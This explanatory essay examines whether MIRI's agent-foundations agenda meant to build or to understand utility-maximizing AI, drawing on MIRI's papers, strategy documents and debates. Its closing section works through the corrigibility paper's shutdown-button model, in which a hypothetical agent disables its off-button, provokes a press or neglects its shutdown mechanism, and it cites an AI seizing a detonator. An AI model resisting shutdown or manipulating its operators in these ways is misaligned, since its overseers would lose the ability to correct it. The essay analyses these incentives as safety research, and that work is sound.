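# Was MIRI's Agent-Foundations Agenda About Building or Understanding Utility Maximizers?

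## What was the agenda, and what is a utility maximizer?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems more capable than people to act in people's interests, and MIRI says it was the first organisation to treat this as a technical problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and at first they wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem in its own right, and most of the institute's research turned to it. The institute took its present name in 2013, and from then until 2018 its researchers concentrated on mathematical questions they thought alignment would depend on.

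MIRI no longer puts its main effort into the agent-foundations agenda. By 2020 its leaders doubted that their research directions, or anyone else's, would succeed in time, and MIRI now argues that the world should stop AI development until someone has solved alignment. Nate Soares, its president, published a book with Yudkowsky in 2025 to make that case. *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (Exame, 2026), an interview with Soares, treats the book as the point where he gave up on the technical approach.

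The best-known statement of that route is Soares and Fallenstein's short technical report, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014). It described the research that MIRI thought people could usefully do long before anyone knew how to build a superintelligence, a system that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. MIRI released the report on 23 December 2014, along with references to six supporting papers, one for each research topic (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014).

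Most people know the report by its later title, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). MIRI renamed it in July 2016 for a Springer anthology due the following year. It was about to start a second agenda, on machine learning, and wanted to prevent confusion between the two. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced the second agenda, which had eight research areas on learning systems, and said that the institute would split its time about evenly between the agendas. "Agent foundations" has since become a general name for mathematical and philosophical research on what it is for a system to reason, decide and pursue goals.

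The two versions share a report number, 2014–8, but the authors revised the wording in between, so quotations from "the agenda" do not always match. For example, the largest part of the work in the first version is the search for an architecture that will "reliably pursue the goals it is given", which the second version changes to "reliably and autonomously pursue a set of objectives".

### Three challenges and six topics

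Soares and Fallenstein start from three challenges: how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it is given, how to specify formally which goals would be good, and how to ensure that the agent cooperates when its programmers try to fix the mistakes that the first versions will contain. "Agent" here means any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal.

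Four of the six topics concern how to make an agent pursue its goals dependably, which the agenda calls highly reliable agent design, or HRAD. To show why reliability is hard, Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to produce an oscillator. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation of only the seemingly relevant parts of the board would not have shown this.

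Research on realistic world-models is about how an agent can learn about, and pursue goals in, a physical world that it is part of. Decision theory is about what makes one action the best available. This is hard because an agent takes only one action and has to work out what would have happened had it taken another. Logical uncertainty is the condition of a reasoner who has all the facts but lacks the time to work out what follows from them. For example, someone may know every part of a complex machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes and still be unable to tell which chute it will be. Standard probability theory, by contrast, assumes that a reasoner sees all the consequences of each hypothesis at once. Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is about how an agent could have good grounds to trust a smarter successor whose choices it cannot compute in advance.

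The remaining topics each address one challenge. Research on error tolerance seeks agents that have no incentive to deceive their operators or resist correction and shutdown, a property MIRI calls corrigibility. Value specification is the problem of getting a system to learn what its operators want when they cannot write it all down. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a superintelligent system that is given the task of curing cancer and steals resources and kidnaps test subjects, because its goal did not include the operators' condition "without doing anything bad".

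The authors open their discussions of both world-models and decision theory by writing the agent's preferences as a utility function and rating its behaviour by expected utility. In each case, they immediately add that this method is incomplete.

### Expected utility

A utility function gives a number to every outcome that an agent might face, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent ranks higher. The numbers need not stand for money or pleasure. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers over everything that might happen, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, gives the standard formula:

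EU(Aᵢ) = Σⱼ p(Sⱼ) · u(Oᵢⱼ)

Aᵢ is one of the actions the agent can take. The Sⱼ are the possible states of the world. Exactly one of them is true, and the agent can't control which. Oᵢⱼ is the outcome of taking action Aᵢ in state Sⱼ, p is the probability of the state, and u is the utility of the outcome. An expected-utility maximizer calculates this sum for each action and takes an action with the highest total.

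Thoma's example is a choice between a year on a boat in the Caribbean and a year at home. She puts the chance that the boat is seaworthy at 50%. A year afloat has a utility of 200 without damage and 20 with storm damage, while a year at home has a utility of 100 whatever the state of the boat. Sailing therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, compared with 100 for staying, so a utility maximizer sails. If the chance were 40%, sailing would have an expected utility of 92 and the maximizer would stay at home.

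Thoma writes that, according to the theory, agents should maximize expected utility "or act as if they did". An agent can therefore meet the requirement without calculating expected utilities, as long as it always chooses what the calculation would favor.

There is a famous reason for thinking that a good many agents might act as if they did. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability attached to each (a 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of B, say). The theorem rests on four axioms:

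- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes M at least as much as L, and N at least as much as M, then it likes N at least as much as L.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the agent's ranking, then some gamble between L and N is just as good, for the agent, as M.
- Independence: the agent's ranking of L and M does not change when someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third lottery N.

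If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u such that the agent prefers one lottery to another if and only if the expected value of u is higher for the first. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function satisfies the axioms.

The proof shows how to build the function, and it is short when there are finitely many outcomes. Give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. By continuity, for any outcome in between, there is a gamble on the best and the worst that the agent finds equally good. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble becomes the in-between outcome's utility. In Thoma's case, the worst outcome is the storm-damaged year and the best is the undamaged one. Life at home is 80 points above the worst outcome on a scale of 180 points, so its utility is 80/180, or about 0.44. This means she would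 be indifferent between staying at home and sailing in a boat with a 44% chance of being seaworthy. Independence then lets one replace every outcome in a complicated lottery with its matching gamble. This reduces the lottery to a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst, and the agent prefers whichever lottery makes that chance larger. Converting Thoma's numbers to a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't change any preferences, because adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, preserves the ranking of lotteries.

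The theorem establishes that a utility function exists whenever an agent's preferences have a certain pattern. It does not imply that the agent contains that function, because the pattern could come from a line of code that computes u, a long table of stored responses, or habits that happen to fit together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing for which calculating with expectations is legitimate.

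The theorem also does not imply that any particular agent obeys the axioms. People violate them in laboratory experiments, and the classic example is the Allais paradox. Coherence arguments address whether a capable AI would have to obey them. These arguments try to show that an agent whose choices do not fit the formula will do worse by its own standards. The axioms also do not limit what the agent wants, so its utility function may favour its own wealth or the welfare of strangers.

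How much the axioms rule out depends on how one describes the outcomes. Thoma gives the example of an agent that prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c, which violates transitivity. But if "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" count as different outcomes, there is no cycle and the agent no longer violates the axiom. If outcomes can always be redescribed this way, the axioms rule out very little. Some philosophers have therefore argued for a further principle. John Broome proposes that rationality sometimes requires indifference between outcomes that differ only in such ways.

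The most ambitious expected-utility maximizer in the agenda is AIXI, a mathematical model that Marcus Hutter published in 2000. Hutter built on an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. The predictor receives one bit of data at a time, treats every computable environment as a possible source of the data, and gives more weight to simpler environments. AIXI also acts. On each turn it reads an input and writes an output that affects the environment, and it chooses its outputs to maximize expected reward, which depends on its inputs. In terms of Thoma's formula, the states are all the computable environments, the probabilities come from their simplicity, and the utility is the reward. No computer could run AIXI, because it is uncomputable. AIXI is also outside the environment it reasons about, connected to it only by inputs and outputs. A real machine would be an embedded agent,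 a smaller part of the world it reasons about, and Soares and Fallenstein note that Hutter's model does not capture the difficulties this brings.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Thoma distinguishes three uses of expected utility theory: making decisions, judging whether someone's action was rational, and interpreting or predicting what someone does. She points out that the theory could be a sound standard for judging choices but a bad method for making them, if people are poor at estimating expected utilities and do better with simple rules of thumb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* likewise distinguishes using the theory to say how people should choose from using it to describe how they do choose, as classical economists often did.

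When someone says that MIRI's agenda was "about utility maximizers", they may mean any of three claims. The design claim is that MIRI intended an aligned AI to be built as an expected-utility maximizer. The forecast claim is that advanced AI will behave roughly like an expected-utility maximizer however people build it. The idealization claim is that the maximizer is a simplified model, useful for exposing problems whatever form real AI takes.

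Each of these claims could be true without the others. An institute might plan to build a maximizer because its researchers believe it is the only kind of machine they could ever verify, while everyone else builds powerful AI out of trained habits that don't add up to a stable ranking of outcomes. The design claim would then be true of this institute, and the forecast claim would be false. The idealization claim would also be false if the formula served only as a specification and did not help anyone understand the systems that others were building.

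Suppose that no one plans to build a maximizer, but training and competition reshape capable systems until their choices fit the formula. Then the forecast claim is true and the design claim is false. The idealization claim could still be true or false, because it concerns what researchers can learn from the model if AI systems do not become maximizers. If every problem they found in the model would disappear in a system that was not a maximizer, the idealization claim would be false too, and the value of the work would depend entirely on the forecast being right.

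The idealization claim alone has a parallel in physics. Engineers use Sadi Carnot's nineteenth-century model of a perfectly reversible heat engine, with no friction or stray heat loss, to find the highest efficiency any engine could reach between two given temperatures. They don't plan to build one, and no working engine runs that way. Someone could likewise treat the maximizer as an idealization while denying both that MIRI wanted to build one and that future AI will resemble one.

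Each claim calls for different evidence. The design claim is about what a few people intended in and after 2014, and the best evidence is what they wrote at the time. Evidence on the forecast claim comes from arguments about what capability requires and from the behavior of trained systems. The idealization claim depends on whether the difficulties researchers find in the model also appear in systems that don't fit it. A person can hold two or all three of these claims.

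Critics of the agenda say its mathematics tied MIRI to a picture of AI as an expected-utility maximizer, and that deep learning has made this picture outdated. In deep learning, engineers train large neural networks on data instead of writing goals into a program. Defenders answer that the agenda was never a plan for building a maximizer. They say MIRI studied maximizers to become less confused about reasoning and optimization, an aim it later called "deconfusion".

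## At the time, did MIRI say it wanted to build an AI or to understand one?

People at MIRI said they wanted both to build an AI and to understand one, mostly in different documents. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein describe research that would provide the understanding needed to design an aligned system later, but they do not say who would design it. In mission statements, talks and strategy papers, especially before 2014, MIRI's leaders spoke fairly openly about building such a system themselves. These aims are compatible, since a group can study a problem to understand it and also hope to use the answer itself.

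### What the agenda gives as its reasons

The agenda can be read as a plan to build something, partly because of its vocabulary. Two of its three main parts have "agent designs" in their titles, and the largest is a search for an agent architecture. Soares and Fallenstein also suggest a rough order of construction. They argue that humans need not solve every problem in advance, because early smarter-than-human systems could do some of the later research if people had good enough reason to trust them. They conclude that researchers should concentrate on whatever understanding is "necessary to construct a minimal reliable generally intelligent system".

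The way Soares and Fallenstein chose their topics suggests instead that MIRI wanted to understand AI. They looked for problems that were tractable, uncrowded, specific to alignment and unsafe to hand over to an AI. They concede that most of the work of aligning a real system can hardly begin until somebody has a working design for one. Until then, researchers can study the problems faced by "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system", which they expect to be useful whether such systems arrive in ten years or in a hundred. People with a particular machine in mind would have less reason to choose problems for their generality. They would also want to cover program verification, the mathematical checking of software. Soares and Fallenstein call it absolutely crucial for very reliable programs, but leave it out because plenty of other researchers already work on it.

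MIRI's reason for not leaving these topics to future AI systems is also about understanding. Bayesian inference is the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Since people know what its ideal form looks like, they might reasonably ask a capable system for better and better approximations. People without probability theory could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would struggle to tell whether they had asked for the right thing.

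Soares and Fallenstein want a formal understanding of AI systems, by which they mean knowing precisely what problem a system is meant to solve and why a given practical system should solve it. They say the second has to wait until practical smarter-than-human systems exist. The agenda is therefore about defining the problem.

MIRI's main illustration is chess. In an 1836 essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because each step in a calculation follows from the one before, whereas nothing in a chess position forces the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could, in principle, play perfectly. It would lay out every legal move, every reply to each of those moves, and so on to the end of every possible game. Then it would work backwards from the finished games,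 assuming that each player always picks the best option, to find the value of each available move.

No computer can build that tree. Practical programs look a limited number of moves ahead and then estimate who is winning. But a programmer who has the tree in mind knows what the program is trying to estimate, and Soares and Fallenstein think it would be hard to justify confidence in a chess heuristic without that knowledge. They want to give general intelligence the kind of foundations that Shannon gave computer chess.

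The analogy supports the view that the agenda was about understanding, since nobody could have run Shannon's perfect player. But the ideal was still relevant to design, because later chess programs also searched trees, only smaller ones. If general intelligence turns out to be like chess, future AI systems will be rough approximations of whatever ideal agent the theorists describe. The analogy alone gives no reason to think general intelligence will be like chess.

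Soares and Fallenstein introduce utility functions as part of defining the problem. They write that formalizing machine intelligence "may seem easy in theory", because one could encode some preferences as a utility function and work out how much expected utility would result from implementing a given agent. They then list what this leaves undefined, such as which possible worlds to consider and how to use a model of the world to score an agent. In this passage the utility function is a way for an outside observer to grade agents, which need not calculate expected utility themselves. The agenda's introduction to decision theory comes closer to describing how the agent itself would work, since it starts from a procedure for choosing the action with the most expected utility. The wording neither commits Soares and Fallenstein to building a maximizer nor rules it out.

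They are more explicit in the discussion at the end, where they respond to the complaint that decision theory and logical uncertainty sound like general AI research, with no special connection to safety. They accept that progress might make intelligent systems easier to design, and that an ideal decision theory could reveal a procedure "for real agents to approximate". But they argue that such progress would help with aligned systems in particular. A general theory of reliable decision-making, "even if it is too idealized to be directly implemented", would supply the concepts people need to design and evaluate safe heuristics. Without one, people would have to judge real systems by intuition.

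That sentence is hard to reconcile with the idea that the formulas were a blueprint. But design is still the goal, because the theory is for people who will one day have to design something. Soares and Fallenstein say they want a formal understanding well before anyone makes design decisions about smarter-than-human systems, and they admit that starting so early risks producing irrelevant work.

MIRI's researchers also didn't assume that other people would build AI according to their theory. They thought that systems made of poorly understood heuristics might reach superintelligence without anyone quite understanding why, and that people would then probably fail to align them. For example, they thought standard methods of reasoning about cause and effect were flawed but might be good enough for a superintelligent machine.

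This worry gave MIRI a preference about what kind of AI people should build. In *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, an overview of its two research agendas, MIRI said it focused on approaches that can be made transparent, and gave as an example "precisely specified decision algorithms, not genetic algorithms". It also saw value, for safety, in having a mathematical equation that defines general intelligence. So when MIRI's researchers said they wanted understanding, they partly wanted AI to come from designs that people could understand.

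### The Jupiter-sized computer

Seven months after MIRI released the agenda, *MIRI's Approach* (Soares, 2015) explained how the institute picked its problems. Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, wrote that its researchers ask what they would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. He claimed that solving the problems they find this way will help people design safer AI systems "regardless of their architecture", and he acknowledged that the claim was controversial.

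Soares's example is a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to some robotic factories, whose owner wants the universe to contain as much diamond as possible. Diamond has an exact definition, carbon atoms each bonded to four others, so the example avoids the difficulty of saying what humans value. The computer is also so large that efficiency hardly matters. Even so, he says, nobody knows how to write a program that would maximize the amount of diamond.

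He contrasts this with tasks that people do know how to solve by brute force. One example is an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. Soares notes that, with enough computing power, a program that is essentially a bounded version of AIXI could learn to answer very well. It would treat computer programs up to some length as hypotheses about the box, and choose the answers that would score highest according to the hypotheses that still fit its observations. It would use only the predicted scores, so it would never have to examine how a hypothesis works inside. If someone could break the box, though, the highest-scoring plan would very likely be to open it and alter it so that it always gave full marks.

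The program gets no score for how much diamond it makes, so it would have to build a model of the world, find the carbon atoms in it, predict how much diamond each plan would produce and carry out a plan that produces a lot. It cannot count the diamond if it cannot look inside its hypotheses. It also has to keep the same goal when it discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. People seem to manage this. They start out knowing about rocks and other people and later learn about atoms and quantum fields, without ever being sure that they have found the most basic level. Soares says that nobody yet understands how to formalize that way of reasoning.

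The diamond machine is a pure maximizer, and it is plainly a device for studying a simplified problem. Soares writes that the point of formal understanding "is not to run the resulting algorithms". Likewise, Deep Blue, the chess program that appeared forty-six years after Shannon's paper, did not compute a full game tree, and the AI company DeepMind was not trying to implement AIXI.

His other comparison is with probability theory, which is useful in AI even though nobody sets out to build a perfect Bayesian reasoner. He thinks neural network researchers could have got quite far without it, but would have been unable to notice, for instance, that a system gives some possibility a probability of zero and so can never learn that it is true. He adds that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out a theory of computation before there were computers to apply it to.

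This is the idealization claim, and the agenda's lead author made it within a year of publication. Defenders therefore did not invent it later, when critics had found their best argument in large language models.

Soares's post also says he expects that any highly reliable AI will need "at least some components built from the ground up for safety and transparency". He says that DeepMind's founders counted the completion of Shane Legg's doctoral thesis as one of four signs that it was time to start working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a broad, roughly human range of abilities. The thesis described how to solve reinforcement learning problems in principle. An idealized theory can encourage people to start building AI even if they never run the theory itself.

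Soares's sketch of how an AI acts in a complex world matters more for the forecast claim. In it, the program models the world, predicts what would happen under various plans, ranks the predicted outcomes and executes a plan that leads to a highly ranked one. Soares calls this wildly simplified, but it outlines a utility maximizer, and he offers it as a description of what an AI program needs to do, whoever writes it. His confidence that the research would be useful for any architecture depends partly on his view of what all capable architectures have in common.

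### Taylor's account of the motivation

By early 2017, MIRI's researchers were trying to explain why their work differed from that of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) directed readers to Jessica Taylor's new write-up of the key motivations for highly reliable agent design. Taylor worked on both of MIRI's agendas.

Taylor distinguishes top-level reasoning, which happens in algorithms that an AI system's designers understand, from subsystem reasoning, which those algorithms produce and the designers do not understand. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the tree search and the training method are at the top level, and whatever the trained network does internally to choose promising moves is in a subsystem.

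She then gives an argument about consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by predicting what they will lead to. People do this when they make plans that take months or years to carry out. The argument runs as follows:

1. The first AI systems capable of "pivotal acts" will be good at consequentialist reasoning. (A pivotal act is an intervention big enough to change humanity's prospects with AI decisively.)
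2. If AI development follows its default path, this reasoning will not be at the top level.
3. It will therefore be in subsystems that the designers do not understand.
4. A subsystem that reasons in this way will probably come with what is in effect a random goal.
5. The default path therefore leads to powerful AI systems with goals that conflict with human interests, and to catastrophe.

One response is for people to use limited AI systems as tools and do the long-range planning themselves. Another is to hope that well-understood algorithms stay in charge, as they seemed to in AlphaGo. A third, the subject of Christiano's research, is to align a messy system whose planning happens in a subsystem. Taylor says the main purpose of HRAD is a fourth response, which is to work out the core of good consequentialist reasoning through theory and then make sure people develop AI within that paradigm.

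That is a stronger statement of purpose than anything in the agenda's discussion section. AI developers would have to adopt a paradigm for AI development, whereas concepts for evaluating heuristics could be useful to anyone, whatever they were building. Taylor acknowledged a gap between this purpose and the agenda's topics. She said nobody had cleanly argued that decision theory, for example, was the right way to study good reasoning, as opposed to thinking about how to train learning systems that plan. She thought the choice rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to put into words.

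Soares replied with a correction: he believed that understanding good consequentialist reasoning would help people design systems in which that reasoning happens "in transparent boxes rather than black boxes", but not that they had to understand it to build a highly capable AI. If he did believe that, he would be less worried, presumably because nobody could then build a dangerous one by accident.

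Neither of them said that the transparent box should contain an expected-utility maximizer. Someone can plan years ahead and still have preferences that violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But Taylor's first premise, that sufficiently powerful AI will choose actions for their consequences, resembles the forecast claim, and her account of HRAD's purpose resembles the design claim. So in 2017, a researcher at MIRI could explain the work as an effort to change how people build AI.

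### Who would do the building

MIRI stated its plans to build an AI in mission statements, talks, conversations and strategy documents, not in the agenda. The earliest of these plans are much older than the agenda.

In 2000 the institute's stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" artificial intelligence. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for AI that is good for people, which he used for many years before "alignment" replaced it. The year after the founding, his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features and cognitive architecture such a mind would need. Looking back on his earliest ambitions in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he admitted that he never had code ready to run but did not consider that an excuse, because he had "proposed and intended to build the gun". In a video posted online in 2011, he said that his job was to work out how to build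 a Friendly AI and then build one, and that someone had to do it and "'Someone' is us".

MIRI's official wording softened between 2007 and 2013. In 2007 the mission was to develop safe, stable and self-modifying AGI. From 2010 it was to develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving AI, among other things. New bylaws in early 2013 listed four purposes: to do research, to raise awareness, to advise others and, last, to "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals".

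Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, said in June 2013 that this wording was a compromise between him and Yudkowsky. He hoped that neither MIRI nor a "functional equivalent" would need to try building Friendly AI, but he thought he had to stay open to the possibility that trying would turn out to be wisest. He wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI or something like it building Friendly AI. That year MIRI cut back on public outreach and shifted its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. The agenda grew out of that shift, at an institute whose bylaws allowed it to build an AI and whose founder expected to need that permission.

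The clearest record of Yudkowsky's intentions is the transcript of a conversation from October 2013 (MIRI, 2014). He and Muehlhauser spoke with three people who doubted MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Yudkowsky said that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem of Friendly AI, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He said he had never had much hope of approaching an unrelated AGI project thirty years later and handing over results that would make its AI safe. The successful project did not have to be in "MIRI's basement", he said, but its members needed to have worked with a high level of concern from the start.

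Steinhardt asked Yudkowsky whether he imagined that programmers would hard-code the AI's values while it learned its beliefs. Yudkowsky replied that he imagined "a meta-utility function that is transparent to the program". An ordinary utility function rates outcomes directly, whereas a meta-utility function would derive its ratings from the AI's model of the world, so what the AI learned could change what it pursued. Yudkowsky thought somebody would have to code this function explicitly.

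He treated values differently from beliefs because errors in values are harder to detect. If an AI comes to believe that things fall upwards, its observations will soon contradict this, and the healthy parts of the system can notice the fault. But if something alters a tenth of its utility function, the system will have no evidence that anything is wrong, even though the other nine-tenths is intact. He estimated that getting the meta-utility function right would be about 10% of the work, and the other 90% would be building the rest of the AI so that the function kept working while the system improved itself.

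The best evidence for the design claim is what MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky, said about a year before the agenda. He described a machine with an explicit goal and a carefully checked core, with learned parts around them. He expected it to approximate Bayesian reasoning, since nobody can compute the real thing, and he wanted something close to mathematical proof only at the core, where the system decides how to modify itself. The machine would therefore not have been a textbook maximizer throughout. When Amodei asked whether a vision module that used neural networks would already be unsafe, Yudkowsky was basically happy to attach one to a Friendly AI, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and that the module shaped only the system's beliefs. He was far more nervous about learned components that chose policies, above all policies for self-modification.

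Muehlhauser said that the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He compared a safe AI to autopilot software, whose engineers use a very different architecture from the one they would choose if they only wanted a working program with little effort. So in 2013 MIRI's leaders already thought the first AGI might well be a mess of learned components, but they wanted a different design because they didn't believe they could make such a system safe. Steinhardt was less convinced that safety had to be built in from the ground up. He suggested that the more safety research people did, the later in development they could add the results.

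In the years around the agenda, MIRI's leaders came to hope for a less ambitious kind of AI. Yudkowsky's earlier idea was a system that would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. A system with such broad authority over the future was later called a "sovereign". The new target was a "task" AI, which would pursue limited goals set by its operators. One of those tasks would have to be a pivotal act, such as preventing anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky's article on task AI, written for an explanatory website called Arbital, seems to date from June 2015. A task AI is less like a maximizer than a sovereign is, because its operators want it to finish a limited job and accept correction, whereas a sovereign would keep improving the world according to its own judgment.

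The agenda is compatible with either target. It has a section on corrigibility and a short discussion of low-impact agents, and it raises the question of what a superintelligence should do if its operators are unsure of their own values. MIRI's machine learning agenda was a separate project. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) asked how designers could keep increasingly autonomous learning systems in line with their operators' interests, including when the objective function does not quite match what the designers intended.

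MIRI made task AI part of its official strategy in an update at the end of 2017. The plan worked backwards from a good long-term future, which MIRI thought would require a stable period in which humanity could think carefully. To reach that period, somebody would first have to end the one in which AGI might cause extinction. MIRI expected this to take new technology, which people would develop with the help of task-based AGI. The plan therefore called for a "minimal aligned AGI", with no more capability than the job required. The update also said that the project building it should have strong security, a commitment to the common good and a detailed understanding of how its own system worked.

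MIRI began a new engineering programme in the same year and hired programmers for it. Soares described the work in November 2018, in the post where he also introduced the word "deconfusion". One theme was a search for new low-level foundations for optimization, which researchers could make transparent and alignable from the outset. These would be an alternative to gradient descent, which engineers use to train neural networks. The researchers wrote a good deal of code in Haskell. MIRI decided to keep most of its new results private by default.

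Of everything MIRI did up to 2018, this programme looks most like an attempt to design an AI. It was separate from the agent-foundations agenda, which MIRI continued to pursue. Critics who say MIRI wanted to replace deep learning with something more transparent have good evidence from 2018. That alone doesn't show that a document from 2014 reflects the same ambition, although MIRI preferred transparent designs from the start.

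### Was the plan to build real?

Wei Dai thinks MIRI wanted to build one. He proposed updateless decision theory, which Soares and Fallenstein count among the promising developments in the field. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he says MIRI's plan around 2013 was "to build a world-altering Friendly AI" and that he had been arguing against it since 2004. As evidence, he cites Muehlhauser's line about MIRI or a functional equivalent creating Friendly AI. He finds it ironic that something everyone on the forum LessWrong knew twelve years earlier is now so hard to document.

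Wei Dai mainly argues that the plan would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. MIRI would have had to put its own controversial views about ethics into a machine that shaped the world. A small team could not have found all the hidden safety problems, so it would have either refused to switch the system on, making the project pointless, or switched it on recklessly. Success would have given a few people enormous power that most of the public would not have entrusted to them. He also believes the plan encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

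Most of these objections apply only if MIRI itself meant to build the AI, and several commenters on the post questioned whether it did. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. In his experience, MIRI planned to make technical progress on alignment, create a public research field around it and help important decision-makers think more clearly. He read the Arbital articles as advice to whoever ended up building very powerful AI. He saw a huge difference between giving that advice and trying to take over the world. Wei Dai removed the phrase "take over the world" from the post after talking to Habryka and Taylor.

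Taylor's recollections support parts of both accounts. She remembered discussions at MIRI about which pivotal acts might work, such as melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. When she suggested using AI to earn billions of dollars, she was told the act had to be much bigger. But she said it was unclear how much influence MIRI expected to have as an organization, and its habit of confidentiality made that harder to judge.

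Another participant, who had entered the field around 2011, accepted that in 2004, give or take a few years, there had been a plan to build a sovereign AI. But this person had understood later discussion of a sovereign mainly as a thought experiment for designers. They reasoned that if a design would be disastrous when given control of the world, it probably has a flaw that would also matter in a smaller but still very difficult task. On this view, the sovereign had the same role in discussions of strategy as the diamond machine had in Soares's post.

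The documents from the years up to 2013 support Wei Dai's view. The founding mission, the 2011 video and the new bylaws all say that MIRI would build an AI or might have to. The evidence for later years is thinner, and much of it is consistent with Habryka's view that MIRI was working out what some other project should do. Wei Dai suggests that memories conflict because people at MIRI had different intentions. He thinks Yudkowsky was both the most influential and the most eager to be personally involved in building a world-altering AI. The 2013 conversation fits this explanation. Yudkowsky talked about going ahead and building the AI, while Muehlhauser wanted technical research largely because nobody else was doing it, because it attracted exceptionally able people and because academics took it more seriously than work on strategy.

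## What do utility maximizers do in the agenda's mathematics?

People remember MIRI's plans differently, but anyone can check its technical papers. In a plan to build a maximizer, the utility function would be a component of the machine, and the research would be about getting it right. In a study of idealized agents, the function might only illustrate a difficulty, or it might not appear at all. It also matters how much of each difficulty would remain in a system that maximizes nothing.

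### The shutdown button

Utility functions are most prominent in the work on corrigibility. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether an expected-utility maximizer could have a utility function that makes it stop when its programmers press a shutdown button, without also giving it a reason to interfere with the button.

In the model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have two utility functions. The working function, W, is an early attempt to state what they want from the agent, and it may contain mistakes. The shutdown function, S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine W and S so that the agent shuts down after a press, makes sure that anything it builds does too, does nothing to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues W.

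The obvious combination is to score the agent by W if nobody presses the button and by S if somebody does. Suppose that running is worth 10, shutting down is worth 5, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. An agent that leaves the button alone has an expected utility of

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5

If it disables the button, it keeps running for certain and gets 10. Disabling the button would still be the better choice if doing so lowered its utility by 2. If shutting down were worth 15 instead, leaving the button alone would give it 12.5 and causing a press would give it 15, so it would try to get the programmers to press the button. Soares and colleagues consider this potentially very dangerous, because an agent that could not reach its own button might deliberately do harm to alarm its programmers.

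*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends AI that seeks its own shutdown, and argues that the incentive to manipulate people is a less serious problem than it seems. If such a system had access to its own off-button, it would simply push it. If it worked out how to escape human control, it would shut down instead of hurting anyone.

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no preference either way, so they tried a variation on a technique by co-author Stuart Armstrong. In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong imagined a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. An AI indifferent to the explosion would have no motive to do so.

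To make their agent indifferent in this way, they add a correction to its utility after a press:

f(a) = E[W | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

Here a is the agent's first action, and E is expected value. The correction is the value the agent expects if it keeps running minus the value it expects if it shuts down, given its first action. In the example, this is 10 − 5 = 5. Shutdown is now worth 5 + 5 = 10, the same as running, so the agent gains nothing by disabling the button. The agent still shuts down after a press, because the correction adds the same amount to every option it has at that point.

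The problem is that the correction depends on the agent's own action. Suppose the agent could give up 0.01 utility to maintain its shutdown mechanism. Running would then be worth 9.99, the correction would fall to 4.99, and the agent would expect 9.99 with or without a press. If it skips the upkeep, a press might lead to a botched shutdown worth −1,000 under S. But the correction would then rise to 1,010, so the agent would still expect 10 and would choose to skip the upkeep. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however little utility the upkeep requires and however much damage skipping it would cause. In their example, an agent writing control software for heavy construction machinery will not make even a slight effort to ensure that the machines halt when someone presses the button.

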